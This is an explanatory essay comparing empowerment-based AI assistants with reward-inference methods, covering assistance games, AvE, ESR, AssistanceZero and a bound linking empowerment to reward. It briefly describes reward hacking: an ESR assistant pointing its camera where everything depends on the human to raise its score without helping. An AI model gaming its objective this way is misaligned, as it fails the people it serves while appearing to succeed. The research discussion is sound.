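# Assisting People Without Inferring Their Rewards: Human Empowerment as an Objective for AI

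## The case for helping people without working out what they want

An AI assistant is a program or robot that acts alongside a person for their benefit. Most research on such assistants assumes the assistant must first find out what the person wants. A smaller line of work drops that step and trains the assistant to increase the person's control over what happens next. It measures control by empowerment, a quantity from information theory that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in *Empowerment* (2005). Du, Tiomkin and colleagues made empowerment an objective for assistants in *AvE* (Assistance via Empowerment, 2020). Myers, Ellis and colleagues argued for this objective at more length in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) and gave a way to learn it in larger environments.

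For example, a person might be in a room with several boxes that are too heavy for them to move, but that a robot assistant can slide. The person wants to reach a particular spot and the boxes are in the way, but the robot doesn't know which spot.

In the field's standard terms, the state is the position of the human, the assistant and every box at one moment. At each step the human and the assistant both choose an action, such as a step, a push or a pause, and the state changes. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward function assigns every state a number for how much the human wants it, which here might be 1 when the human stands on the right spot and 0 otherwise. If the assistant knew the reward function, it would face an ordinary planning problem. Since it doesn't, the usual approach is reward inference, which means watching which way the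 human walks and finding a reward function that would make walking that way sensible. The best-known family of methods for this is inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the human acts optimally or nearly optimally. Even under that assumption, many reward functions fit the same few steps.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified two problems with having a robot learn a person's reward function by watching them and then act on it. A robot that copies the reward function of someone who wants coffee in the morning would try to get coffee for itself. Giving the robot the fixed objective of maximizing the human's reward easily solves this. The harder problem is that people behave differently when they expect help. They point, explain and demonstrate slowly, and a method that assumes people always pursue their goals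 efficiently will misinterpret these actions.

Their remedy was the assistance game. Before play begins, a starting state and a parameter θ, which fixes the human's reward function, are drawn at random. The human sees θ, while the assistant knows only the probability of each value. At each step, both players act, see each other's actions, and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, the two actions and the hidden parameter. The assistant doesn't have to be told to learn about θ, or the human to teach it, because learning and teaching both raise the shared reward.

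In one of their examples, a human makes two items, each a staple or a paperclip, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Working alone, the human would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that treats this as an expert's choice, and has no prior leaning, would infer that the human likes staples much better and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human had instead made one of each, worth 0.02 less than two staples, a robot that read this as a signal of the human's preferences would have made 50 of each, worth 50.

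### Control as a quantity

Klyubin and colleagues came to empowerment from a different problem. They wanted a single drive that could serve any organism or robot, in place of a utility function that a designer has to write for each task. Their examples were money, which gives a person more options, and the board game Othello, where play improved once people noticed that having more available moves tends to be good in itself. Counting actions is too crude, though, because several actions may lead to the same result and one action may lead to different results on different occasions. So they turned to mutual information, the amount by which knowing one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For an action X and an outcome Y, in bits, it is

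$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x)}{\sum_{x'}p(x')\,p(y\mid x')}.$$

The value depends on p(x), that is, on how often the agent chooses each action. Empowerment removes that dependence by taking the largest value that any choice of actions could achieve. For a sequence of n actions Aⁿ starting at time t, and what the agent perceives n steps later, S₍t+n₎, it is

$$\mathfrak{E}=\max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n;S_{t+n}).$$

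Suppose the human in the room can stay put or step in one of four directions, and we look one step ahead. With a box on every side, all five actions leave the human in the same place, so empowerment is zero. If one box is moved away, two outcomes become possible. A human who chose evenly among the five actions would move in the free direction one time in five, which gives about 0.72 bits. Choosing that direction half the time would give 1 bit, which is the maximum and therefore the empowerment. With all four sides open, empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits.

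Because empowerment is a maximum over action distributions, it measures the influence a person could have. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress in *Empowerment – an Introduction* that the distribution that achieves this maximum need not resemble anything the agent does, so a person who never leaves the chair can have as much empowerment as one who paces the room. Myers and colleagues use a variant, effective empowerment, that measures only the influence of the human's actual behaviour.

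Klyubin and colleagues had an agent's own control in mind, whereas Du and colleagues rewarded an assistant for increasing a human's control. Their assistant maximizes R_original + c · E_human, which does not include the human's goal. R_original covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, E_human is the human's empowerment, and c sets the balance between them.

### The argument

Myers and colleagues start from the premise that what people do is only weakly linked to what they want. People act suboptimally, they may not know their goals, and their preferences change. In the room, the human might take a wrong turn, look for somewhere pleasant to stand without having a spot in mind, or change their mind halfway across. Reward inference can allow for mistakes if it has a reasonably good model of how people make them, but if the model is wrong, the inferred reward is wrong too. *A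 Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) goes further and treats people's goals as non-identifiable, meaning that more observation would not determine what they are. Its proposed objective is defined in terms of the goals a human might have, without specifying which one they have now.

The next premise is that an assistant that competently pursues a slightly wrong reward function can do harm instead of helping. Du and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that controls four doors, A to D. A person heads for C, but the robot guesses B and opens that door, leaving the person shut out. The premise applies most strongly to an assistant that acts on a single guess with full confidence. In the assistance game, the assistant is already supposed to weigh every reward function that remains plausible. Empowerment is also a stand-in for what the human wants, though it requires no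 estimate of those wants. The premise doesn't establish whether empowerment errs less badly than an inferred reward.

The argument also depends on the claim that greater control serves many goals at once. In the four doors example, door A is too small for the person, and D leads to the same place as C, so opening B and C lets them reach every possible destination. An assistant can work this out without knowing where the person is going. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis et al., 2025) similarly argues that when language models help people, quickly bringing them to states with many choices will be useful to the most people.

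The case depends mostly on this claim, which is less safe than it looks. Klyubin and colleagues noticed early on that, to maximize empowerment, an animal living in total darkness should keep both its eyes and an organ for producing flashes, even if seeing its own flashes was no use to it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) has since proved a version of the worry for assistants. An assistant that maximizes empowerment can prefer an interface with wide influence over things the human does not care about to one that would let the human attain every goal they might hold. The problem hardly arises in the room with boxes, because position is the only thing to control there and every goal is a position.

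If these premises hold, the assistant should increase the human's control without trying to infer the goal. Myers and colleagues compare this with raising a child. A good parent equips the child to make consequential decisions and flourish, rather than deciding the best outcome in advance. The comparison makes the proposal look somewhat better than it is. Parents also restrict a child's control, for example by locking the medicine cabinet, because they have a view of what is good for the child, and this assistant lacks such a view by design. But the analogy does convey how little the method requires, since Myers and colleagues need to assume only that the environment contains actions that belong to the human, and need no theory of why the human takes them.

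Du and colleagues give another reason, which applies even if inference is easy. Suppose heavy objects block a hallway and a robot knows that a person wants to get to the far end. The robot could clear a path or carry the person. Both satisfy the goal, but an assistant that aims to increase the person's ability to act will clear the path.

### The human in the middle of the grid

Du and colleagues built the room as a gridworld, a grid of cells where everything moves one cell at a time. A simulated human walks greedily towards a goal cell and cannot move the boxes. The assistant can push a box into any adjacent open cell, and it sees the human and the boxes but not the goal. In the harder of the two starting positions, the human stands in the centre with a box on each of the four sides. In the other, two boxes trap the human in a corner.

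The rival assistant inferred the human's goal by keeping a probability for each candidate goal and updating these probabilities after every human step. Du and colleagues tested three sets of candidates: two cells including the true goal, two cells without it, and every cell on the board. The empowerment assistant used no candidate goals. It simulated 1,000 random futures and took the logarithm of the number of distinct final arrangements of the human and boxes. Each condition had 100 trials with random goals, and a trial failed if the human had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps. The step counts below are means over successful trials only.

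| Assistant | Candidate goals | Human in centre | Human in corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference | Two, with the true goal | 100%, 2.57 steps | 100%, 4.35 steps |
| Goal inference | Two, without the true goal | 55%, 3.3 steps | 92%, 4.51 steps |
| Goal inference | Every cell | 50%, 2.27 steps | 90%, 4.35 steps |
| Empowerment | None | 100%, 4.8 steps | 100%, 5.24 steps |
| Assistant that knows the goal | The true goal | 100%, 1.91 steps | 100%, 4.1 steps |

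Goal inference clearly works better when the list of goals is short and correct. It never failed in that case, and from the centre the human reached the goal in little more than half the steps. When the list left out the true goal or included every cell, about half the trials from the centre failed. The 2.27 steps in the third row don't make up for those failures, because that figure excludes the trials that never finished.

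The failures occur because an assistant that is mistaken or unsure about the goal sometimes puts a box on the goal itself. The human walks up to the box and waits. Because the human has stopped moving, the assistant gets no new evidence about the goal, its probabilities don't change, and it has no reason to move the box again, so both stand still until time runs out. Du and colleagues observe that switching to empowerment at that point would end the deadlock, since moving the box away would give the human more options. They suggest hybrid methods for this reason.

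The experiment is good evidence that a plain version of reward inference can fail badly when the list of goals is wrong or long. But a person standing still beside a box is also giving a clue about their goal, and a better model of the human would use it. The experiment also did not include an assistant that played the assistance game well. Such an assistant would put some value on learning the goal, and might nudge the box aside to see what the human did. The timing problem behind the failure is still real. *MindZero* (2026), which trains models to infer goals as a person acts, describes the same problem in another gridworld, where late inference leaves little to help with and an early wrong guess can incur large penalties.

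### A game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

For years, supporters of empowerment could also point out that nobody had solved a large assistance game. Earlier work used small grids and about ten possible reward functions. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) then solved one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in *AssistanceZero*. The two research groups overlap, as Anca Dragan is an author of *AssistanceZero*, the original assistance game paper, *AvE* and the 2024 empowerment paper.

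The game takes place in a copy of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells with ten block types, including air. The human can see the plan of the house they have to build, while the assistant sees only the grid and the human's actions. Both players gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose a point for each one wrongly placed or removed. People built the houses for an earlier project, and the researchers set some aside for testing.

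Once the researchers fix a model of how the human plays, the game becomes a planning problem for the assistant alone, in which only the goal is hidden. They first tried PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong and lost points, so it learned to stop placing them and did almost nothing. The best of the main variants built 7% of the house.

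AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. It extends AlphaZero, an algorithm that reached superhuman play in chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AssistanceZero's network also predicts the goal and the human's next action, and the search uses both predictions to simulate how each possible action would turn out. The goal prediction gives a probability for each block type in each cell, about 11,000 numbers in total, so the method doesn't have to list all 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. When paired with a simulated human that imitates recorded players, the assistant built 27% of the house. The human's placing and breaking actions fell from 200 to 158, while the share of the house completed rose from about 71% to 80%.

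The researchers then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants modelled on commercial practice. One learned to predict the human's next action without seeing the plan and acted when it was confident, much as autocomplete does for programmers. The other received further training on recordings of an expert human helper. A more capable simulated human needed 245 actions alone, 240 with the first assistant, 241 with the second, and 179 with AssistanceZero. The researchers did not compare AssistanceZero with an empowerment assistant, so the result does not show which of those two approaches works better.

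Laidlaw and colleagues also tested AssistanceZero with 16 people, who each built the same house five times. The first time was for practice. They then built it alone, with the further-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in varying order. On average, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the further-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several liked how it responded to corrections, removing similar blocks after a person broke one or two wrong ones.

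So reward inference can scale. The number of goals matters less than whether they have a structure that a network can learn. On the small grid, an assistant failed half the time when every cell was a candidate goal. In Minecraft, another assistant did well with vastly more candidates, because houses have similar walls and roofs and each human action gives evidence about the rest of the house.

Work with language models has weakened two more of the premises. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, acknowledge that earlier assistance games assume fixed preferences from a known set. They replace the fixed θ with a set of plain-language goals that can grow and shrink during a conversation, so "buy cake ingredients" can become a dairy-free vanilla cake for twelve. An assistant that uses language can also ask users what they want.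 Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that simulates the likely answers to a question and asks it only if the expected improvement outweighs the bother to the user. In simulated household tasks it satisfied 56 to 59% of users' hidden preferences, against 44% for a model trained specifically to ask, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. In the room with boxes, such an assistant could simply ask "where are you going?" The users in those tests were simulated, and real ones may answer less helpfully.

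### Where the argument still has force

AssistanceZero needed three things that an ordinary setting may not supply: a stock of houses from which to learn what goals look like, recordings of people building them, and a reward that a program could calculate exactly. It also depended on the model of the human. Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants with eight different models, and those trained with a near-optimal builder did worst when paired with the others. This directly supports the first premise of Myers and colleagues, since it shows that assistance suffers when the model is wrong about how people are imperfect. An empowerment assistant still has to observe or simulate what the human can do, but it needs neither the stock of goals nor the reward.

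The participants in the Minecraft study also saw the finished house as a see-through overlay on the game. They knew what they wanted, and it did not change while they built. This was sensible for measuring help, but the study did not cover the people for whom the argument matters most, who have no plan yet or are making it up as they go. They may have no settled goal to infer, and asking them will get a vague answer. Keeping several options open for such a person is reasonable, provided that they are options the person might want.

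Helping without inferring what someone wants is also reasonable early on, before any definite goal is evident. The Minecraft assistant behaves a little like this when it digs out a foundation, which requires very little knowledge of the house, and waits for more evidence before doing anything that depends on the details. Empowerment could give an assistant something useful to do while it waits or when inference has stalled, which is the hybrid that Du and colleagues had in mind.

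In the Minecraft assistance game, a block earns the same point whoever lays it, so the score ignores whether the person wants to build the house themselves and have help only with the heavy lifting. The general form of the assistance game could account for this preference, because its reward may depend on who does what. But a designer would have to think of the preference and write it in, or the assistant would have to infer it along with everything else. An assistant that aims to increase the person's own control would, for example, clear a hallway and let the person walk down it themselves.

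## What effective empowerment measures and what it guarantees

Classical empowerment is the most influence a person could have over what happens next. Effective empowerment is the influence they do have, given how they and the assistant actually behave. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* the definition is

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I(a^H_t;\,s^+\mid s_t)\Big].$$

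Here π_H and π_R are the policies of the human and the assistant, aᴴ_t is the human's action at step t, s_t is the state in which they take it, and s⁺ is a later state. The number of steps between s_t and s⁺ is random and equals k with probability (1−γ)γᵏ⁻¹, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the average is ten steps. γ also gives less weight to the human's later influence.

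Suppose the human stands in a corridor with two doors, each leading to a different room. At every step they try one door. If a box blocks it, they stay in the corridor; otherwise, they enter the room and remain there for good. With both doors open, only the human's first choice has any effect, so the sum equals its first term.

| Doors | How the human chooses | Effective empowerment | Classical empowerment |
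|---|---|---|---|
| Both blocked | In any way | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Both open | Each door half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Both open | Left door 90% of the time | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |
| Both open | Always the left door | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Because the objective is a sum over time, the assistant also has a reason to take actions that only help later. If it needs three steps to clear the boxes, it gets nothing during those steps and then 0.9³ of a bit, or about 0.73. An assistant that considered only the present step would have no reason to start clearing them.

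Myers and colleagues chose effective empowerment partly because it is easier to estimate. An assistant can observe what the human does, but not what the most influential possible human would do. They also think it is a better target, because it counts only the futures that the human's behaviour leads to. If the assistant opened a third door, to a broom cupboard that the human never enters, classical empowerment would rise from 1 bit to 1.58 bits and effective empowerment would not change.

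The last row of the table shows the drawback. A human who always tries the left door scores 0 whether that door is open or blocked by a box, so the assistant gains nothing by clearing the one door this person uses. In the version of the objective that Myers and colleagues use for their proof, the state includes everything the human has done so far, so a habit that shows up in that record also lowers the score.

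People with a clear goal are often predictable to anyone who knows it, but their actions can still score well if the goal varies from person to person or day to day and the assistant can't tell which one applies. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved, for a closely related measure, that if each goal fully determines what the human does, everything the actions convey about the outcome is information about which goal the human has. But someone who picks a door by tossing a coin also scores 1 bit, so a high score can come from randomness as well as from choice.

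*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between the two measures with a hiker. The hiker maximizes classical empowerment by climbing to a peak with many trails leading down and staying there. To maximize effective empowerment, the hiker has to walk down different trails on different occasions.

### The size of the set of futures

Myers and colleagues also explain the objective geometrically. Each action gives a probability distribution over future states, which they draw as a point. If the human sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, the result is a point between the two, so the available actions mark out a shape. When boxes block both doors, the two points coincide. Opening the doors moves the points to opposite ends of a line. The assistant's task is to make the shape large.

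The distance in this picture is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely each future is under one distribution than under another. Mutual information is the average distance from the human's average future to the future each action leads to, weighted by how often the human takes each action. If the human uses the doors equally, both rooms are 1 bit from the average. If they go left 90% of the time, the average is closer to the left room, which is 0.15 bits away, than to the right room, which is 3.32 bits away. The weighted mean is then 0.47 bits.

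Myers and colleagues state that mutual information equals the distance to the furthest future. For the human who usually goes left, that would be 3.32 bits, more than three times the maximum for a choice between two doors. The two are equal only when the human's choice probabilities maximise mutual information. Ji and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2024 paper, give the precise version. Classical empowerment is the radius of the smallest ball that contains every reachable distribution, and at the optimum every behaviour in use lies on the surface of that ball. The error does not affect the objective, which uses the average distance. But the "size of the set" describes classical empowerment better than effective empowerment, which also depends on how often the human uses each part of the set.

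### A lower bound on reward

An assistant could increase a person's influence without making them any better off. Myers and colleagues address this worry with Theorem 3.1, which they believe to be the first formal link between maximizing empowerment and maximizing reward:

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_\gamma(\pi_H,\pi_R)}\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{e}\,J.$$

J is the human's discounted reward, averaged over all the reward functions the human might have and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. β measures how reliably the human picks better actions, with each action's probability proportional to e^(β × value). With β = 0, the human acts at random. With β = 2, a human choosing between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0 takes the better one 88% of the time.

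The theorem also assumes that rewards are spread uniformly, so every state is equally likely to be the one the human wants. Every state must be reachable, and γ must be close enough to 1, though the theorem gives no threshold. Information is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats. If β = 2 and effective empowerment is 0.04, J must be at least e × 0.2 / 2, or about 0.27.

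Reachability must mean that the human can always get back. If the doors lead to rooms with no way out, a human who uses both doors equally often has an effective empowerment of 0.69 nats. With β = 2, the theorem's lower bound on J would then be 1.13, which is above J's maximum. So the guarantee does not cover irreversible choices like the one in the table.

The bound can be very weak for reversible choices. Suppose γ is 0.99, and the human can switch rooms at every step and uses both about equally. Each choice then affects the sampled future state only about one time in a hundred, and the whole sum is about 0.005 nats. With β = 2, the theorem guarantees a J of about 0.1. If the room the human wants is worth 1 and the other is worth 0, this is less than the 0.5 they would earn by choosing at random at every step.

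The theorem also does not show that raising empowerment raises reward. If empowerment rises from 0.04 to 0.09, the guaranteed minimum rises from 0.27 to 0.41, but the theorem still allows J itself to fall from 0.8 to 0.5. J is an average over possible rewards, so it can also rise while the person in the corridor does worse. For a given empowerment, the guaranteed minimum is lower when people are more rational. At an empowerment of 0.04, it falls from 0.27 to 0.14 when β rises from 2 to 4.

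Ji and colleagues proved a newer bound that does not involve β. It applies to a single agent that has learned a set of behaviours and picks the best one once it knows the reward. If rewards are random and independent across states, with no state favoured, the agent's expected reward is at least about half the mutual information between behaviours and future states. They stress that the bound cannot be used to rank situations, and give an example in which two reliable options carry more information than three unreliable ones but yield less reward.

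For example, two doors that each lead reliably to their own room give a person 1 bit of empowerment. Three doors that each lead to their own room 80% of the time, and to each of the other two rooms 10% of the time, give 0.66 bits. If the rooms' values are independent draws from the same normal distribution with mean zero, a person who knows the values can expect 0.56 standard deviations from the two reliable doors and 0.59 from the three unreliable ones. An assistant that maximizes empowerment would choose the two doors, even though the person can expect slightly more from the three.

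Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, consider a simpler case in which one person makes one choice, with no assistant, and every outcome counts as a possible goal. For each outcome, they take the highest probability of reaching it that any action gives, then add these probabilities. Classical empowerment is at most the base-2 logarithm of the total. With two open doors, the total is 2, so the limit is 1 bit, which equals the empowerment.

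The proof compares each action's distribution over outcomes with a reference distribution that gives each outcome a probability proportional to its best chance. Under any action, an outcome's probability is at most its reference probability multiplied by the sum of all the best chances. The distance from the reference to any action's distribution is therefore at most the logarithm of that sum. Mutual information cannot exceed the average of these distances, so it has the same upper bound.

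So in this setting, high empowerment means that a fully rational person can attain many outcomes. Heitzig and Potham point out that the inequality stops holding as rationality falls, if the chances reflect the person's actual rationality. Someone who gets through the door they want only 60% of the time has a total of 1.2, or 0.26 bits, but their classical empowerment is still 1 bit.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues tested how closely empowerment and attainment agree in 1,000 randomly generated environments, none designed to separate the two. Each environment had 50 states. In every state the human made one choice among eight actions, with five possible outcomes, each of which was a possible goal. The researchers ranked the states in each environment by classical empowerment and by how well a rational human could attain the goals. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 means the same order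 and 0 means no relation. This is moderate agreement under favourable conditions, because the human could influence only outcomes that were possible goals.

Mutual information also ignores which action leads where. If someone secretly swapped the rooms behind the doors, a human who used both equally would still score 1 bit but end up in the wrong room every time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove the same point for the information that outcomes carry about goals. In their example, an interface that gives people what they intended 90% of the time carries 0.9 bits, and so does a swapped version that never gives them what they intended. Theorem 3.1 avoids this problem by assuming the human knows what each action leads to.

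### How the proof works

The proof goes through a quantity that the assistant never calculates, which is how much the human's actions reveal about their reward function. When γ is close to 1, the sampled future state is usually very far ahead. If the human can always get back, one trip through the left door has no lasting effect by then. What the human wants does last, since someone who prefers the left room will tend to be there next week as well. So in the limit, an action tells us about the distant future only by telling us something about the reward R. Information cannot increase as it passes along such a chain, which gives

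$$I(a^H;s^+)\le I(a^H;R).$$

The next step bounds how much a noisy human's action can reveal about the reward. Suppose there are k actions with values between 0 and 1. Lemma B.2 shows that someone who knows the reward function still has at least log k − (β/e)² nats of uncertainty about which action the human will take. Without that knowledge, the uncertainty is at most log k, so the action reveals at most (β/e)² nats about the reward.

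Lemma B.3 then tightens this limit to (β/e)² times the square of the average value the human obtains. That average becomes J, and taking square roots gives the theorem.

The tighter bound in Lemma B.3 does not seem to follow from Lemma B.2 as written. In a small example that is not in the paper, one door is worth 1 and the other 0, each door is equally likely to be the good one, and β = 1. The human picks the good door 73% of the time, which reveals 0.111 nats about the reward. This is within Lemma B.2's limit of 0.135 nats. But the average value is 0.73, so Lemma B.3's limit is (0.73/e)², or 0.072 nats, which is less than the 0.111 revealed.

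The gap between the best and worst actions, which is 1 in this example, controls the information, but Lemma B.3 uses the smaller average value instead. The example checks one step of the proof and does not refute the theorem, which assumes a uniform distribution of rewards rather than two possibilities. A version of the step that uses the gap follows from Lemma B.2, so a theorem of similar form may still be provable. Until someone repairs the step, the exact constant β/e warrants some caution.

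Myers and colleagues present empowerment as a way to help people without assuming that they follow an underlying reward function. But to prove a guarantee about reward, they have to assume that the human has one and follows it with a fixed degree of reliability. The algorithm doesn't need this assumption, so it can still run when people behave differently, but then the theorem no longer guarantees anything about how well they will do.

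### An assistance game with a different score

Myers and colleagues use the same setting as the original assistance game paper and adapt its notation. However, their assistant's score is the mutual information between the human's action and the future, rather than the human's reward, so the assistant's problem no longer includes the hidden parameter that determines that reward. Ellis and colleagues, in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, accordingly call empowerment methods "a special case of assistive games" in which empowerment replaces the human's reward.

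The setup is an assistance game only in a loose sense. In an assistance game both players receive the same reward, whereas here the human pursues their own reward and the assistant pursues empowerment. Myers and colleagues suggest thinking of the result as an equilibrium between the two objectives. The reward in an assistance game also depends only on the state, the actions and the hidden parameter. Empowerment depends on the human's habits as well, so the same open doors can give 1 bit of empowerment or 0.47 bits, depending on how the human tends to act.

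The substitution changes what the assistant has reason to do. Suppose it has time to clear only one of the two doors, and the human is equally likely to want either room. In an assistance game, clearing a door at random would satisfy the human half the time, while asking first would satisfy them every time, so the assistant has reason to ask unless the harm from the delay outweighs the benefit. For an assistant that maximizes empowerment, the two doors are equally good, because clearing either gives the human the same amount of influence. If the human says "the right one" and then tries only the right door, both options score 0 and the assistant still has no reason to prefer the right.

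If the human's words count as actions, the assistant scores higher when their answer determines which door it clears, because the words then affect the future. But the objective doesn't reward the assistant for working out what the answer means, since it would score just as well by always clearing the door the human did not ask for.

Ellis and colleagues count it as an advantage that the assistant asks no questions, since questions interrupt people and can make an assistant tiresome to work with. That is fair when the assistant can clear both doors and leave the choice to the human. When it can clear only one, it needs to know which one the human wants, and a short question would usually be worth the interruption.

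## How the objective is learned, and how well it works

To calculate effective empowerment exactly, an assistant would have to know how likely every later state is after every human action. This is easy for a corridor with two doors but impractical for most environments. Earlier methods simulated many possible futures or learned a full model of how the environment changes, and both approaches struggle as the environment grows. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* instead uses an algorithm called Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), which learns only how much more likely a given action makes a given future.

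### From recorded behaviour to a reward

The algorithm first records the human and the assistant acting together. It then draws training examples from this record. Each example pairs a state and the actions taken in it with the state reached a random number of steps later.

Three neural networks turn these into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The vector φ(s, a_R, a_H) represents the state together with both actions, φ′(s, a_R) leaves out the human's action, and ψ(s⁺) represents a later state. The networks learn by matching. From a batch of N moments and the N later states that followed them, they have to pick the true future of each moment. The score for pairing moment i with future j is the inner product φᵢ·ψⱼ, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. Training adjusts the networks to raise

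$$\log\frac{e^{\phi_i\cdot\psi_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\phi_i\cdot\psi_j}},$$

the log-probability of choosing correctly. A second term does the reverse and picks the true moment for each future. The vectors φ′ go through the same exercise with the same ψ. This kind of training is called contrastive, because the networks learn by telling true pairs from false ones.

To match well, the networks have to capture how much more common a future is after this moment than in the record as a whole. If training succeeds perfectly, then for any later state g, and up to a constant in each line,

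$$\phi(s,a_R,a_H)\cdot\psi(g)=\log\frac{P(g\mid s,a_R,a_H)}{P(g)},$$

$$\phi'(s,a_R)\cdot\psi(g)=\log\frac{P(g\mid s,a_R)}{P(g)}.$$

Subtracting the second line from the first removes P(g) and leaves the assistant's reward:

$$r=\log P(g\mid s,a_R,a_H)-\log P(g\mid s,a_R).$$

The reward is large when knowing the human's action makes the future that occurred much easier to predict. Its average is the mutual information between the human's action and the future. The leftover constants shift every reward by the same amount, which doesn't change the best policy if all episodes have the same length.

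In the corridor, suppose both doors are open, the human uses them equally often, and the left room makes up a quarter of all later states in the record. The human tries the left door. Given that action, the left room is certain, which is four times its usual frequency, so the first inner product is log 4, or 1.39. When the action is not given, the left room has a probability of one half, twice its usual frequency, so the second is log 2, or 0.69. The reward is the difference, 0.69 nats, which equals the 1 bit that the exact definition gave for this situation. If boxes block both doors, the two predictions are the same and the reward is 0.

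A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then changes the assistant's policy to increase the discounted sum of these rewards. The networks train on the behaviour the new policy produces, and the cycle repeats. When Myers and colleagues had the assistant maximize only its immediate reward, it did far worse in the gridworld than when it also counted future rewards (γ = 0.9).

The definition of effective empowerment does not include the assistant's action, but giving that action to the networks improved learning, especially on crowded grids. It also changes what the reward measures. Suppose that as the human chooses a door, the assistant tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the rooms behind the two doors. The human ends up in each room half the time whichever door they choose, so their effective empowerment is 0. But ESR's reward would still average 0.69 nats, because the networks receive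 the assistant's action, and given that action, the human's choice determines the room. This mismatch requires an assistant that acts unpredictably at the same moment as the human, so it may be rare in practice.

### Boxes and kitchens

The first test used the gridworld that Du and colleagues had built for AvE, which had two boxes, and added versions with 5, 7 and 10. With two boxes, ESR and AvE earned similar rewards, though ESR took longer to learn. With more boxes, ESR did clearly better, and AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random. AvE's random simulations seem to guide the assistant poorly when the grid has many boxes.

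The second test was Overcooked, a video game in which two players share a kitchen and score points for the dishes they serve. The assistant received an image-like view of the kitchen, and its partner was a program trained to imitate recorded human players. The table gives the average reward in three kitchen layouts.

| Layout | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
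| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR earned the most reward in every layout, 21% to 40% more than the random assistant. Reward inference never clearly beat the random assistant, and in the Cramped Room it earned little more than half as much. AvE earned almost none there. This suggests that in a small kitchen, a partner who stands in the wrong place can be worse than one who moves at random.

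In one Coordination Ring episode, the ESR assistant waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one to the same pot, although another pot was nearly full. An assistant trained to serve as many dishes as possible might well have finished the fuller pot first. The ESR assistant followed the human's choice of pot because doing so gave that choice more effect on what happened next.

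These results are good evidence that ESR can learn something useful in a setting too large for AvE, but weak evidence that empowerment beats reward inference. The inference baseline used IQ-Learn, which learns from demonstrations how valuable each action is and then works back to a reward. This baseline couldn't beat random actions, so its performance is little evidence about reward inference in general. An assistant that treats the inferred reward as settled is also not playing an assistance game. *Scalably Solving Assistance Games* (Laidlaw et al., 2024), an early version of the AssistanceZero work, showed in the same year that such games were feasible to solve. Comparing ESR with an assistant that plays such a game well would be a much stronger test.

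No real person took part either. Myers and colleagues acknowledge this and name three technical limits as well:

- ESR has to observe the human's actions, which is simple in a game and harder in a home, where it may be unclear which movements count as actions.
- The assistant learns by trial and error alongside the human. Each run took five to ten hours of computing even with a simulated partner, and few people would put up with a robot that was still finding out what boxes do.
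- ESR assumes that the human and the assistant share one state space. If the assistant could narrow what it observes, it might raise its reward without helping anyone. A robot could, for instance, point its camera at the one corner of the room where everything depends on the human.

### Finishing the predictable part

Empower, the method in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, avoids the first two of these problems by working with text. It applies to code completion, where a language model suggests the next part of a program and the programmer either accepts the suggestion or rejects it and keeps typing. The model has direct access to what the programmer types, and training requires only finished programs, so no one has to take part in trial-and-error training.

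The idea is to treat routine code as an obstacle the assistant can remove. Routine code is predictable, so writing it gives the programmer little influence over how the program turns out. The assistant should write that code and stop where the programmer has a choice to make.

To build a training example, Empower cuts a human-written program at a random point. A language model then estimates the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. Empower multiplies these probabilities in order and keeps the longest stretch whose product stays above a cutoff. For example, if the next four tokens have probabilities 0.95, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.3, the running products are 0.95, 0.86, 0.81 and 0.24. With a cutoff of 0.80, the assistant is trained to write the first three tokens and then stop. The model estimating the probabilities is given the code so far but not the problem the programmer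 is solving, so a token counts as predictable only if the code itself makes it predictable.

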